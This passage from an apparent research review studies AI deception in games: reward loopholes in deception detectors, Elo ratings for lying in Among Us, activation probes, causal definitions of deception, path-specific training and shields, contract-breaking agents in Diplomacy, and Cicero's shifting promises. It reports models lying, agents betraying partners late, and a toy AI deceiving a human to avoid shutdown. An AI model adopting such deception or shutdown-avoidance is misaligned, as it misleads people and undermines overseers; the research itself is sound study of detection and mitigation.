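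It first learned from model answers. In the reinforcement stage, it wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the program added up five rewards for each answer. The training method, which Zhang and colleagues also used, compares an answer's total R with the rest of its group:

A = (R − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

Answers with a positive A become more likely. If a component gives all 16 answers the same score, it raises R and the mean equally and cancels out. A component that is at its maximum for every answer therefore provides no training signal. Four of the five original rewards saturated in this way.

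Two of them could reach their maximum without the detector identifying anyone. One simply checked that the answer contained a complete hypothesis for every player. The other scored suspicion ratings as

0.6 × share of players with a valid rating + 0.4 × share of Evil players rated Strong or Extreme

Under the original suspicion reward, a detector that rates everyone Extreme gets the maximum score. In the revised set of rewards, the hypotheses have to match the real roles. For each pair of one Evil and one Good player, the suspicion reward is now 1 if the Evil player has the higher rating, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise, so rating everyone Extreme scores only 0.5.

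The effect is easy to work out from the published definitions. The table assumes a well-formed answer that rates the players it names as Extreme and the rest as Minimal:

| Answer | Original total | Revised total |
|---|---|---|
| Names both Evil players | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Names all four players | 4.67 | 3.67 |
| Names two players, one of them Evil | 4.30 | 3.50 |

Under the original rewards, accusing everybody earns almost as much as the right answer and clearly more than a half-right guess. The fifth reward, an F1 score, contributes to this by giving a detector 0.67 for naming all four players but only 0.5 on average for picking two at random. Under the revised rewards, accusing everybody still earns slightly more than a half-right guess, but the right answer now earns much more than either.

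The results matched this arithmetic. When Saad and colleagues trained on the answers alone, the detector named about three players per round with the original rewards and about two with the revised rewards. Across 25 held-out games, it named exactly the right pair at the end of 36% of games before reinforcement learning, 33% after training with the original rewards, and 64% after training with the revised rewards.

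A version that also had to label each speaker's tactic succeeded in 18 of the 25 games (72%). Claude Opus 5.5 also got 18, while GPT-5.6 Sol got 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 12. With 25 games, gaps of two or three mean little, and the detector, unlike the other models, had trained on the same kind of synthetic dialogue. In 20 games between people, the detectors identified Evil players from round to round better than the untrained model did, but did not reliably name the right pair at the end.

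A designer can do this check before training by writing down the simplest behavior that satisfies each component and adding up its score. Honesty components need the check as much as detection components do. An agent that never says anything would earn the full reward for never saying anything false, and Sarkar and colleagues' silent Crewmates show that agents do find such solutions. A saturated component can still be worth logging, because a fall in its score would show that something had broken.

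### Rating models as deceivers and detectors

The agents trained so far are small models, and their scores reflect a mix of persuasion, deduction and luck. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tried to measure deception and its detection separately in models that had not trained on the game. Their text version of the game has five Crewmates and two Impostors, and gives each model the rules but no examples or suggestions of how to deceive.

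They define lying as intentionally saying something factually incorrect, and deception as a true or false statement or an action that aims to mislead and gain an advantage. (They give hallucination as an example of lying without deception, which doesn't fit their own definition, since a hallucination isn't intentional.)

Each model has two Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. Deception Elo changes after games as an Impostor, and Detection Elo after games as a Crewmate. If an Impostor has rating R_i and the Crewmates' average is R_c, its expected chance of winning is

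E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_c − R_i)/400))

and its new rating is R_i + 32(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Every model starts at 1500. An Impostor rated 200 points above the crew should win 76% of the time, so a win then adds only about 8 points.

In 2,054 games between 18 models available in April 2025, reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher Deception Elo than the rest, but smaller and non-reasoning models were about as good at detection. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that frontier models were getting better at deception but not at detecting it.

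The game's design could account for part of that pattern. An Impostor is one of two and a Crewmate is one of five, so a single model's skill affects the result less when it plays for the crew. Detection ratings would therefore be closer together than deception ratings even if the models differed as much at detecting as at deceiving. Deception Elo also counts every Impostor win, including those that come from killing efficiently or running out the clock. AVCORP avoids the team-size problem by having each model reason alone when testing detection. It found clear differences between newer models, though on only 25 games.

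### Looking for deception inside the model

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also looked for deception in the models' activations, the numbers that a neural network computes at each layer as it processes text. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take these numbers as input, on layer 20 of Phi-4, a 40-layer model from Microsoft. One training set contained questions and answers with an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest. Other training examples came from existing research on honesty and did not involve Among Us.

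The researchers then tested the probes on the game, where GPT-4o-mini had labelled each step for lying and for deception. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained on one of the outside datasets scored 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception.

These scores are very high for a probe that never trained on the game, but it's less clear what the probe detects. The deception labels correlate closely with being an Impostor, and the prompt tells each model its role, so a probe that detected only whether a player is an Impostor would score almost as well. The researchers raise this possibility and show scores for individual words, where the probe does respond to deceptive thinking. A stricter test would compare an Impostor's deceptive statements with its harmless ones. *Telling FIBS* makes this possible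 by labelling role and falsehood separately.

Milkowski and Weninger's March 2026 study of Llama 3.2 found that most deceptive talk was vague rather than false. So the labels also matter because a probe can learn to catch such talk only if the labelling model marked it as deceptive.

Sparse autoencoders can also be used to look for deception. They break activations down into thousands of features, and another language model usually gives each feature a short label. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested how well ten features related to honesty or dishonesty distinguished Impostors from Crewmates. The best feature, labelled as the assistant promoting honesty, scored 0.967, and one for acts of deception scored 0.851. Five scored close to 0.5. A feature for contexts involving deception scored 0.182, so it was more active in Crewmates, perhaps because they spend the game talking about deception.

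DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) got a much worse result from such features in *The Secret Agenda*. Their test, based on the party game Secret Hitler, starts a model in the sixth round as the hidden leader of one side. The other players demand to know which side it is on, and it will probably lose if it tells the truth. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

That is weak evidence of how often they lie, because each model had between 2 and 30 trials. A model that lied 10% of the time would have a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 trials but only a 19% chance in 2.

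When a Gemma model lied in this game, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" mostly stayed inactive. Only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because the methods, models and games differed. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso measured how well each feature separated two roles and reported the best ones, while DeLeeuw and colleagues looked for activity in features whose labels sounded relevant. Even in Among Us, most of the features with promising labels were useless, and the best one had a label about honesty. Labels seem to be a poor guide to which features to watch, so the features used in a detector would have to be chosen by testing.

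Turning such features up or down failed to make Llama 3.3 70B more honest in either study, so a feature can evidently accompany deception without controlling it. In Among Us, small changes didn't affect how Impostors played, and large ones made them hallucinate. In Secret Agenda, the model kept lying about its side whichever deception features were adjusted, although the same technique could stop it from mentioning bananas.

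DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with unlabelled features in a different task, in which a model acting as a stockbroker could trade on inside information. The overall pattern of feature activity separated responses that made the trade from refusals. But the features that differed most concerned securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades, so they may only reflect whether a response contains a trade. The categories also recorded whether the model traded, not whether it deceived anyone about it.

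### Ability and willingness

A high Deception Elo shows that a model can win when the game makes it an Impostor. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso distinguish this ability from willingness to deceive. Secret Agenda leaves the model slightly more choice, since it assigns the model a role but does not require it to lie.

LieCraft, a hidden-role game by Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026), lets players choose whether to take a deceptive role. Saad and colleagues cite it as evidence that frontier models deceive other agents when doing so serves an objective.

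When models can choose their role, their willingness to deceive and their ability to do so can be measured separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model takes the deceptive role in 80% of its games and wins 40% of those, while another takes it in 10% and wins 70%. The first wins by deception in 32% of all its games and the second in only 7%, so the first is the greater threat to opponents, even though the second would have the higher rating if ratings were based on win rate in the deceptive role.

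The second model's 70% might also overstate its ability, if it takes the role only when its chances look good. Assigning roles at random, as Among Us does, removes that bias, so a thorough evaluation would include both games with chosen roles and games with random ones. Even then, a model's choice of role would show its willingness to deceive only within a game that invites deception.

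## Causal games: removing the reward that passes through a false belief

Most of the detectors so far don't determine whether an agent sent a misleading message on purpose or by accident. A causal model of the game can test for intention because it traces how an action leads to a reward. A researcher can hold one step along the way fixed and check whether the agent would still have acted as it did. The model also shows how much of the reward comes through another player's belief, so a designer can leave that part out of training.

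### A game drawn as a graph

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced structural causal games. Such a game is a graph with nodes for chance events, decisions and rewards. An arrow means one node affects another, and an arrow into a decision shows what the player knows when making it. The decisions are unspecified until the players choose their policies.

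*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) uses this framework to define deception. Its main example is a small war game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats, and the target sees this action before deciding whether to attack.

The graph has five nodes: the signaller's type, its action, the target's action and the two rewards. The type affects the signaller's action and both rewards. The signaller's action directly affects the target's action and the signaller's own reward. The target's action affects both rewards. The graph has no node for the target's belief, so an observer has to infer it from the target's action.

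The signaller earns 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 for the action that suits its type, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. Suppose the target attacks only signallers that retreat. The table compares an honest signaller, which retreats when it is weak, with one that always defends:

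| | Honest signaller | Always defends |
|---|---|---|
| Signaller's reward when strong | 3 | 3 |
| Signaller's reward when weak | 1 | 2 |
| Signaller's average reward | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Target's average reward | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Always defending earns slightly more, and it forms an equilibrium with the target's policy. The target can't gain by attacking defenders, because nine in ten of them are strong. The target would also play the same way against an honest signaller, which makes the war game simpler than the one-bet poker game, where the caller's best policy changed with the bettor's. If only 30% of signallers were strong, the war game would resemble poker, and a weak signaller would defend 3/7 of the time at equilibrium.

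Hammond and colleagues build on Judea Pearl's work on causality, which distinguishes three kinds of question. For a signalling game, examples are how likely a signaller is to be weak given that it retreated, what would happen if somebody forced it to retreat, and what the target would have done in a finished game had it known the signaller's type. The answers also depend on whether the players learn of a change before they choose their policies, which the frozen caller in poker could not do. In a causal game, a change that players learn of before choosing their policies is a different intervention from one they learn of afterwards. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to changes that only some players can see.

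### Three conditions for deception

Under the definition by Ward and colleagues, a signaller deceives a target about a proposition φ if

1. the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision,
2. the target believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. the signaller does not believe φ.

Here a player believes φ if it acts as though it knew φ was true and would have acted differently had it known φ was false. In the war game, φ is "the signaller is strong". When a weak signaller defends, the target leaves it alone, as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, but it would attack if it knew the signaller was weak. The target therefore falsely believes φ. This definition doesn't allow for degrees of belief, so with these payoffs a target that is 51% sure of φ and one that is 99% sure both count as believing it. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous measure might be more precise.

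The third condition excludes honest mistakes, such as a tennis umpire who misjudges a ball and believes the call. It is slightly looser than the informal definition applied to Red's alibi, because the signaller does not have to believe that φ is false. In the war game, the deceptive signaller always defends, so its behaviour doesn't depend on its type. By the behavioural test, it therefore believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak, even though it observes its type directly.

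Intention is the hardest condition to define. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) illustrates its test for intention with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knows the fire will destroy it, because he would still light the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway.

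In the formal version, an agent with policy π intends an outcome if there is an alternative policy π̂ for which

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with the outcome fixed as it is under π]

where U is the agent's total reward. The set of fixed outcomes must also be as small as possible, which keeps out side effects such as Alice's car.

In the war game, always defending earns 2.9 on average and the honest policy earns 2.8. If weak signallers were guaranteed not to be attacked, the honest policy would earn 3.0, because a weak signaller could retreat safely. The signaller would then have no reason to prefer always defending, so it intends the target not to attack. If only strong signallers had this guarantee, the honest policy would still earn 2.8. The signaller therefore has this intention only when it is weak, which is when the target's belief is false.

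The test fixes the target's action instead of its belief, but in this game the action reveals the belief. The test also does not classify a submarine as deceptive if it honestly reports a minefield's position to another submarine, but noise in the channel leaves the other with a false belief. The first submarine intended to influence the other's decision, but not to make it choose wrongly.

The deception bonus from Rescue the General would be zero in the war game, because a signaller that always defends leaves the target's estimate of its type unchanged. The causal test still detects deception because it compares the signaller's policy with an honest alternative.

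*AI Deception* defines deception without requiring intention, as signalling that systematically causes false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. The two definitions disagree about side effects. Suppose a weak signaller also earned its extra point for defending. It would then defend even if the target never attacked, so it would not be deceiving under the definition with intention. The definition in *AI Deception* would probably count this as deception, since the target would still spare weak signallers by mistake. The earlier paper *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) also avoided beliefs and intentions, defining only an incentive to deceive. One of its examples was an AI that misleads a human as a side effect of pursuing accurate predictions.

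### Cutting the path

In the 2024 paper, Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the graph has a path from the agent's decision, through that outcome, to the agent's reward. In the war game, this path runs from the signaller's action through the target's action to the signaller's reward. If the designer removes that path during training, the signaller has no reason to learn to influence the target.

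*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes how to do this. The designer first marks part of the world as delicate, meaning that it is hard to write a good reward for it and that an agent with a motive to change it could easily do harm. People's political beliefs are one of the paper's examples. The training program then calculates rewards as though the delicate part had taken a reference value, whatever the agent did.

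Let a be the signaller's action, ā a default action, and t(a) the target's response to a. The signaller's total gain from choosing a over the default splits into two parts:

U(a, t(a)) − U(ā, t(ā)) = [U(a, t(ā)) − U(ā, t(ā))] + [U(a, t(a)) − U(a, t(ā))]

The first bracket is the direct gain with the target's response held fixed, and the second is the gain from changing that response. A path-specific objective trains the agent only on the first.

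With retreat as the default, the reference response is to attack. For a weak signaller, defending instead of retreating loses 1 directly and gains 2 through the target's response. The full split is:

| Signaller | Total reward | Part through the target | Left for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, defends | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, retreats | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong, defends | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Strong, retreats | 0 | 0 | 0 |

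A weak signaller trained on the total reward defends, because defending earns it 2 and retreating earns it 1. If it is trained on the last column instead, it retreats. A strong signaller defends in both cases, so the policy changes from always defending to the honest policy of defending only when strong. In the actual game, the signaller's average reward falls from 2.9 to 2.8, and it no longer deceives the target in the 10% of games where it is weak.

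The strong signaller's honest defence loses the same 2 points as the weak signaller's bluff, because the method removes all the reward that passes through the target's belief, whether or not the belief is true.

The choice of reference value makes no difference here, because fixing the target's response at "don't attack" would raise every entry in the last column by 2 and leave the signaller's choices unchanged. It does matter in a game from Farquhar and colleagues, where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push that person into a river. If the person's position is fixed as "on the path" during training, pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the reference were "in the river", the agent would try the short path and get stuck behind the person.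 Farquhar and colleagues suggest basing the reference on a trusted policy, on how the delicate part normally changes, or on its current state. The reference must not depend on what the agent does, because that would restore the incentive.

The reward at stake can be much larger than in the war game. In the 2022 paper, Ward and colleagues describe an AI that is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with human preferences, and a human who can shut it down. The AI earns 10 for staying on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. An unaligned AI also loses 1 by helping people and gains 1 by not helping. In the equilibrium they describe, it helps anyway, stays on and earns 9. If the path through the human's decision were removed, it would consider only the −1 for helping and the 1 for not helping, so it would stop helping. The human would then shut it down, leaving it with −9.

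An agent with no incentive to deceive can still cause false beliefs. For example, a weak signaller that liked defending for its own sake would still mislead the target. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add the condition that the delicate part must be stable, meaning that an agent with no motive to change it is unlikely to do harm. They demonstrated the problem in a simulated recommendation system whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift.

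### A shield against deceptive policies

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) compared this method with shielding. A shield checks what an agent is about to do and substitutes something safe if the check fails. The shield in this paper checks whole policies during training, starting from a reference policy that the designer knows is safe. When training finds a policy that gets more reward, a program tests it in every possible setting of the game against the three conditions for deception from *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli). If the signaller would deceive the target in any setting, the program rejects the policy and keeps the reference. Otherwise, the new policy becomes the reference.

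Both methods were tested in the war game and in a betting game. In the betting game, chance picks a number X from 0, 1 and 2. The signaller sees X and sends one of the three numbers to the target, which then bets on the value of X. The signaller usually earns a reward only when the target is right. With probability 0.1, though, it can earn more if the target bets on the next number up (counting 0 as the number after 2). An honest signaller always sends X, while a deceptive one sends the wrong number when that earns it more.

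Training was a minimal form of reinforcement learning in which the signaller played with random settings and policies. The target kept its equilibrium policy throughout, which is reasonable because its best policy in both games is to trust the signal, whether the signaller is always honest or occasionally deceptive.

Sahbane and colleagues describe performance only in words. The figures below follow from the games' rules and the policies the agents learned, assuming that a signaller with nothing to learn from sends numbers at random:

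| Training | Deceptive? | War game reward | Betting game reward | Target's correct bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | Yes, in both games | 2.9 | Highest possible | 90% |
| Path-specific objective | No | 2.8 | Below the best honest policy | 33% |
| Shielding | No | 2.8 | Best honest policy | 100% |

Both methods stopped the deception. Sahbane and colleagues conclude that shielding tends to earn more reward, but only the betting game supports this, since the two methods tied in the war game. The games have only two and six settings, and the best policies are easy to work out by hand. The experiments therefore confirm that the algorithms work as intended, but are very weak evidence about how either method would perform in a larger game.

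### What happens to honest signals

The betting game shows that path-specific objectives can remove useful information along with deception. The signaller earns reward only through the target's bet, so removing that path gives every signal the same training reward, whatever reference value is used. The target then gets no information about X and does much worse than it did with a signaller that deceived it one time in ten.

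Most of the games in earlier sections are more like the betting game than the war game. In Among Us, cutting the path from speech to votes would remove Red's reason to give a false alibi, but also Pink's reason to mention seeing Red outside Electrical. In Diplomacy, a similar cut would also remove the reward for persuading an ally to keep a sincere agreement.

A more precise method would drop the reward only when the target's resulting belief is false. In the betting game, the signaller would keep only what it earned from correct bets, so it would learn to send X. Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Sahbane and colleagues tried this. The method would require checking the target's belief after every signal, and an honest signaller would also lose reward whenever noise garbled its message.

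### Graphs, beliefs and reference policies

Both methods need a causal graph. A game's rules determine most of it, although the designer still has to decide which parts count as delicate. Experiments alone generally cannot measure a path-specific effect that spans several time steps, because nobody can observe the same run both with and without the agent's influence, but a game simulator can replay the run with one path held fixed.

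Shielding also requires checking enough settings. Sahbane and colleagues suggest sampling them when there are too many to test, but sampling can miss rare deception. The deceptive policy in the betting game misleads the target in 10% of games, so a random sample of 20 settings would miss it about 12% of the time. If a policy deceived in one setting out of a thousand, a random sample of a thousand would miss it 37% of the time.

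The reference policy has to be good as well as safe. Suppose the shield for the war game started from "always retreat". If the target were certain not to attack, that policy would earn 2.1 and always defending would still earn 2.9. A check that fixed only the target's action and compared these two policies would find no intention to deceive, so it would accept the deceptive policy as the new reference. Starting from the honest policy avoids this, but the designer must already know what honest play looks like. Sahbane and colleagues say it is unknown whether the shield converges to good safe policies.

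No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested either method in a larger game with hidden information. Researchers have applied only the intention test to more complex agents. In the video game CoinRun, one agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it kept running right. By the test in Ward and colleagues' 2024 paper, getting the coin was not enough of a reason for its policy. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, changed course to get the coin, so by the same test it intended to get it.

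The same paper applies the test to the language model GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Its advice changed once help was certain, so by the test, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user help.

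Another example shows how the test can fail. GPT-4 translated instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous. In the war game, a researcher can guarantee one outcome and leave everything else alone, but a sentence added to a prompt may change several things at once.

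It is also hard to determine what a language model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a researcher tells a model that φ is false and its answer changes, the researcher can't easily tell whether the model has changed its belief, started role-playing or decided to mislead.

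Researchers still use causal models to study these problems. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the single-agent version of the graphs to formalise how one might get an AI system to reveal what it knows. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested two families of open-weight models on guessing games and stock trading. Some behaviour that looked deceptive arose without the mechanism proposed to explain it. In other tests, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for deceiving. Shkolnikov cautions that even this result does not show that the model acts as an agent when it deceives.

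## Diplomacy agreements: sanctions for broken promises

Path-specific objectives and shields change how the deceiver trains, so only someone who controls that training can use them. Other players can still discourage deception by treating a player worse after it breaks its word. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) tested this in Diplomacy with agents that sign formal agreements instead of writing messages. These agents wait for a player's orders and compare them with the agreement, so unlike the detector CTRL-D, they do not have to guess whether a promise is sincere.

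### Two kinds of agreement

The agents started from networks trained to play Diplomacy without communication, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. One network generates candidate moves and another estimates each player's chance of winning. Both stayed fixed throughout the experiments. Kramár and colleagues added a way for two players to agree on contracts that restrict what they may do in the next turn only.

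The first protocol, Mutual Proposal, offers a single contract, peace. Under this contract, neither side may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else do so. The contract takes effect if both players propose it. An agent simulates the next turn with and without peace, and proposes peace if it improves the agent's own chance of winning.

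Under the second protocol, Propose-Choose, a contract lists every order that both sides will give. Each player proposes one contract to each of the others, then chooses one from all the contracts that involve it. Two players have a deal only if they choose the same contract, so a greedy proposal usually fails. Agents therefore look for contracts with a high value of

(d_i − d_i⁰) × (d_j − d_j⁰)

where d is a player's estimated chance of winning under the contract and d⁰ is its chance without it, allowing for deals it could make with somebody else. This is the Nash bargaining solution from game theory. A contract that adds 3 percentage points to each player's chance scores 9, while one that adds 5 points for one player and 1 for the other scores only 5.

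Baseline Negotiators, which always kept their contracts, won more often than agents that could not negotiate. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game and was larger under Propose-Choose.

### Breaking contracts and punishing the breaker

Two other types of agent sign contracts in the same way but do not always keep them. A Simple Deviator chooses its orders as though it had signed nothing. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partners will keep their contracts, and compares the best move it can find with the best move that respects its own. It breaks a contract if doing so is worth even slightly more.

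Both types beat the Baseline Negotiators, which restrict their own moves, get attacked, and then sign with the same player again next turn.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. After a partner breaks a contract, a Binary Negotiator refuses to deal with it for the rest of the game. A Sanctioning Agent actively tries to make the breaker lose. From then on, it chooses moves that maximise

V_i − αV_j

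where V_i is its own estimated chance of winning, V_j is the breaker's, and α, set to 1 in the experiments, controls how much it cares about revenge. Suppose that one move leaves the agent with a 20% chance and the breaker with 30%, and another leaves them with 18% and 15%. The agent would normally prefer the first move, but a Sanctioning Agent takes the second. It gives up 2 points to cost the breaker 15.

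The table compares win rates across the different mixes of agents. Each mix in the first four rows played 10,000 games.

| Pairing | How often the first type won, relative to the second |
|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiators and silent agents | Up to 1.56 times with peace contracts, up to 2.49 times with full contracts |
| Conditional Deviators and Baseline Negotiators | Two to three times |
| Conditional Deviators and Binary Negotiators | A much smaller advantage, or a disadvantage |
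| Conditional Deviators and Sanctioning Agents | Much less often when Sanctioning Agents were the majority |
| One Learned Deviator and six Sanctioning Agents | 1.017 times with peace contracts, 1.010 times with full contracts |

Refusing to deal with a player that broke a contract is the weaker defence because the breaker loses only future contracts with the player it betrayed. Bachrach and Kramár call this a mild reaction in *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (2022), a summary of the work. Even a Sanctioning Agent reacts only to contracts broken with itself, so other players deal with the breaker as before.

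### Waiting for the right moment

Conditional Deviators do badly against Sanctioning Agents partly because they break contracts for tiny gains early in the game, which leaves plenty of time for revenge. The Learned Deviator in the last row is more patient. Like an exploiter in league training, it adapts to a fixed set of opponents, in this case six Sanctioning Agents. It keeps every contract until two conditions hold:

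φ > t_φ and ψ < t_ψ

Here φ is the immediate gain from breaking the contracts, measured as the value of the best move minus the value of the best move that keeps them. ψ estimates how much retaliation could hurt the agent. Kramár and colleagues ran a grid search over the thresholds t_φ and t_ψ to find the pair that won most often. Once both conditions hold, the agent behaves like a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game.

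With the best thresholds, the Learned Deviator honoured 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of its full contracts. It broke contracts late, on average at turn 82 with peace contracts and turn 93 with full contracts, in games that lasted an average of 101 and 110 turns respectively. It won about 53% of the games in which it broke a contract, but it waited for favourable positions before doing so, so this figure doesn't show how much breaking a contract improved its chance of winning.

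Betrayal also looks rarer as a percentage of contracts than as a percentage of games. Under Propose-Choose, a player has at most one contract per turn, so breaking 0.3% of them could still mean one broken contract for every three games of 110 turns.

The Learned Deviator's advantage was tiny. Assuming every game had one winner, it won about 14.5% of games under the peace protocol, compared with about 14.3% for each Sanctioning Agent. The researchers ran a little over 40,000 games for each threshold setting, so the standard error of that gap is about 0.2 percentage points. They also picked the best setting from a grid, so the advantage may be partly luck.

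The honesty condition from the hidden-role games helps to explain the timing. In that example, a lie gained 3 points, and losing a partner's cooperation cost c = 1 point in every later round, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. If partners catch every broken promise and only T rounds remain, the future loss is

γc(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

This comes to 7.9 points with 20 rounds left, 3.1 with four left, 2.4 with three left and zero on the last turn. The same lie loses points overall with four rounds left but gains them with three.

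In Diplomacy, the strength of the punishment also varies, and ψ is meant to capture this. It is the smaller of two numbers: the winning chance of the strongest player with whom the agent has a contract, and the combined winning chance of everyone except the agent and that partner. ψ is therefore low when the partner is too weak to do much damage, and also when the partner is the agent's only serious rival and would be trying to damage it anyway.

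When only two players can still win, their chances of winning add up to 1, so V_i − V_j equals 2V_i − 1. The same move maximises both this difference and V_i, so the Sanctioning Agent plays exactly as it would if it were not sanctioning the other player, and its threat disappears even if many turns remain.

People often play Diplomacy similarly, keeping their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the game's design rewards this, which seems likely, since their agent found the pattern by adjusting only two thresholds. Having only two thresholds to adjust also limits the result, because an agent free to learn any policy might find subtler ways to exploit its partners, such as steering them into contracts that are bad for them.

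### The cost of punishing

Sanctions also depend on players being willing to impose them. A Sanctioning Agent gives up some of its own chance of winning to hurt a player that breaks a contract, while the other players share the benefit of a weaker rival. It gives up more when it has many breakers to punish. If nobody breaks contracts, Sanctioning Agents behave exactly like Baseline Negotiators, so an agent that would no longer punish breakers does just as well until one appears.

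Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only near an equilibrium. If the agents kept learning, they might stop punishing or start breaking contracts themselves. Bachrach and Kramár suggest repeating the interaction over several games or adding a reputation system, either of which would give players something to lose after the last turn.

### Cicero's promises and its changing plans

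Meta's agent Cicero had a different safeguard: its designers tied its messages to its planned moves, as Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). A planning program chooses an intent, which is a set of orders for Cicero and the player it is addressing. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters then writes a message that fits the intent. The current orders for Cicero in the intent are always the ones it plans to give.

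To train the language model, the researchers needed to label human messages with the intents behind them. The orders that players later gave were unreliable labels, because a player might have lied or changed plans after sending a message. The researchers used a lie detector to select exchanges that looked truthful, and trained a second model on these to predict orders from dialogue. They used that model to label the rest of the data, then trained the language model to write messages that matched the labels.

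Experts judged 93% of Cicero's draft messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version without intents. A filter then removed drafts that seemed to contradict the plan. In a test on 1,013 messages, it caught 65% of the contradictory ones and discarded 24% of all messages. These figures suggest that about 3% of the messages Cicero sent contradicted its plan, or about four per game. The estimate is rough because the two tests used different messages and Cicero had other filters.

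Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people and scored more than twice their average. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that they had achieved this while keeping its dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but acknowledged that Cicero sometimes sent messages that contradicted its plans.

This account is compatible with the broken promises that *AI Deception* documents, because Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message and plays the latest version at the end of the turn. It doesn't have to keep an earlier plan that it has told another player about.

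The German offer to France from the discussion of CTRL-D shows how this can happen. Suppose Cicero plays Germany and offers to support the French army's move out of Burgundy. With the same invented values, attacking Burgundy is worth 0.33 to Germany if the French army leaves and 0.20 if it stays, and supporting France is worth 0.25 in either case. Before France replies, Cicero gives the army a 30% chance of leaving, so an attack is worth 0.24 and Cicero sincerely plans to help. When France accepts, that chance rises to 90% and an attack becomes worth about 0.32, so Cicero now plans to attack because France believed its promise.

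The planner does give some weight to the conversation. It chooses the action a that maximises

u(a) + λ log τ(a)

where u is the estimated value and τ(a) is the probability that a model of human players gives to the action after this dialogue. With λ at 0.003, the weight is small. If the conversation makes support 90 times as likely as an attack, support gains a bonus of only 0.003 × log 90, or 0.0135. The attack is ahead by 0.067, so λ would have to be about five times as large for Cicero to keep its word. A larger λ would make it imitate people more closely in everything else too, and people also break promises.

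Another of Cicero's filters makes it harder for France to learn that the plan has changed. The filter discards messages that would lower the expected value of Cicero's planned orders, so that Cicero doesn't reveal an attack to the victim. It would probably discard a message warning France about the change. The original offer was not a lie by the definitions used for Red's alibi, because it matched Cicero's plan at the time. But staying silent after the plan changes is concealment, which the filter makes more likely.

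Cicero also reasons about dialogue only in terms of the current turn. It does not estimate how a broken promise will affect a relationship later, so the prospect of retaliation, which restrains the Learned Deviator, has little influence on the messages it sends.

Studies of Cicero's games with people have not settled how often it misleads them. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports on two dozen games in which players marked messages they thought were deceptive, and concludes that Cicero's difficulty with deception and persuasion limited its communication. This is consistent with its broken promises, since a change of plan takes no skill at lying. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, an account of the same games, quotes one of the researchers, Jonathan May, calling the amount of deception an important and difficult question. Researchers cannot answer it from players' suspicions,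 but they could by comparing each message with Cicero's plan at the time and the orders that followed.

### Declarations and actions in language models

Two studies from 2026 compared what language-model agents announced with what they then did. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) put 20 agents based on GPT-5 mini into a game about industry, war and a shared environment. Everyone loses if the environment is used up, and the instructions falsely stated that agents could regenerate it. Each turn, an agent could declare whom it would attack next, or that it would attack nobody.

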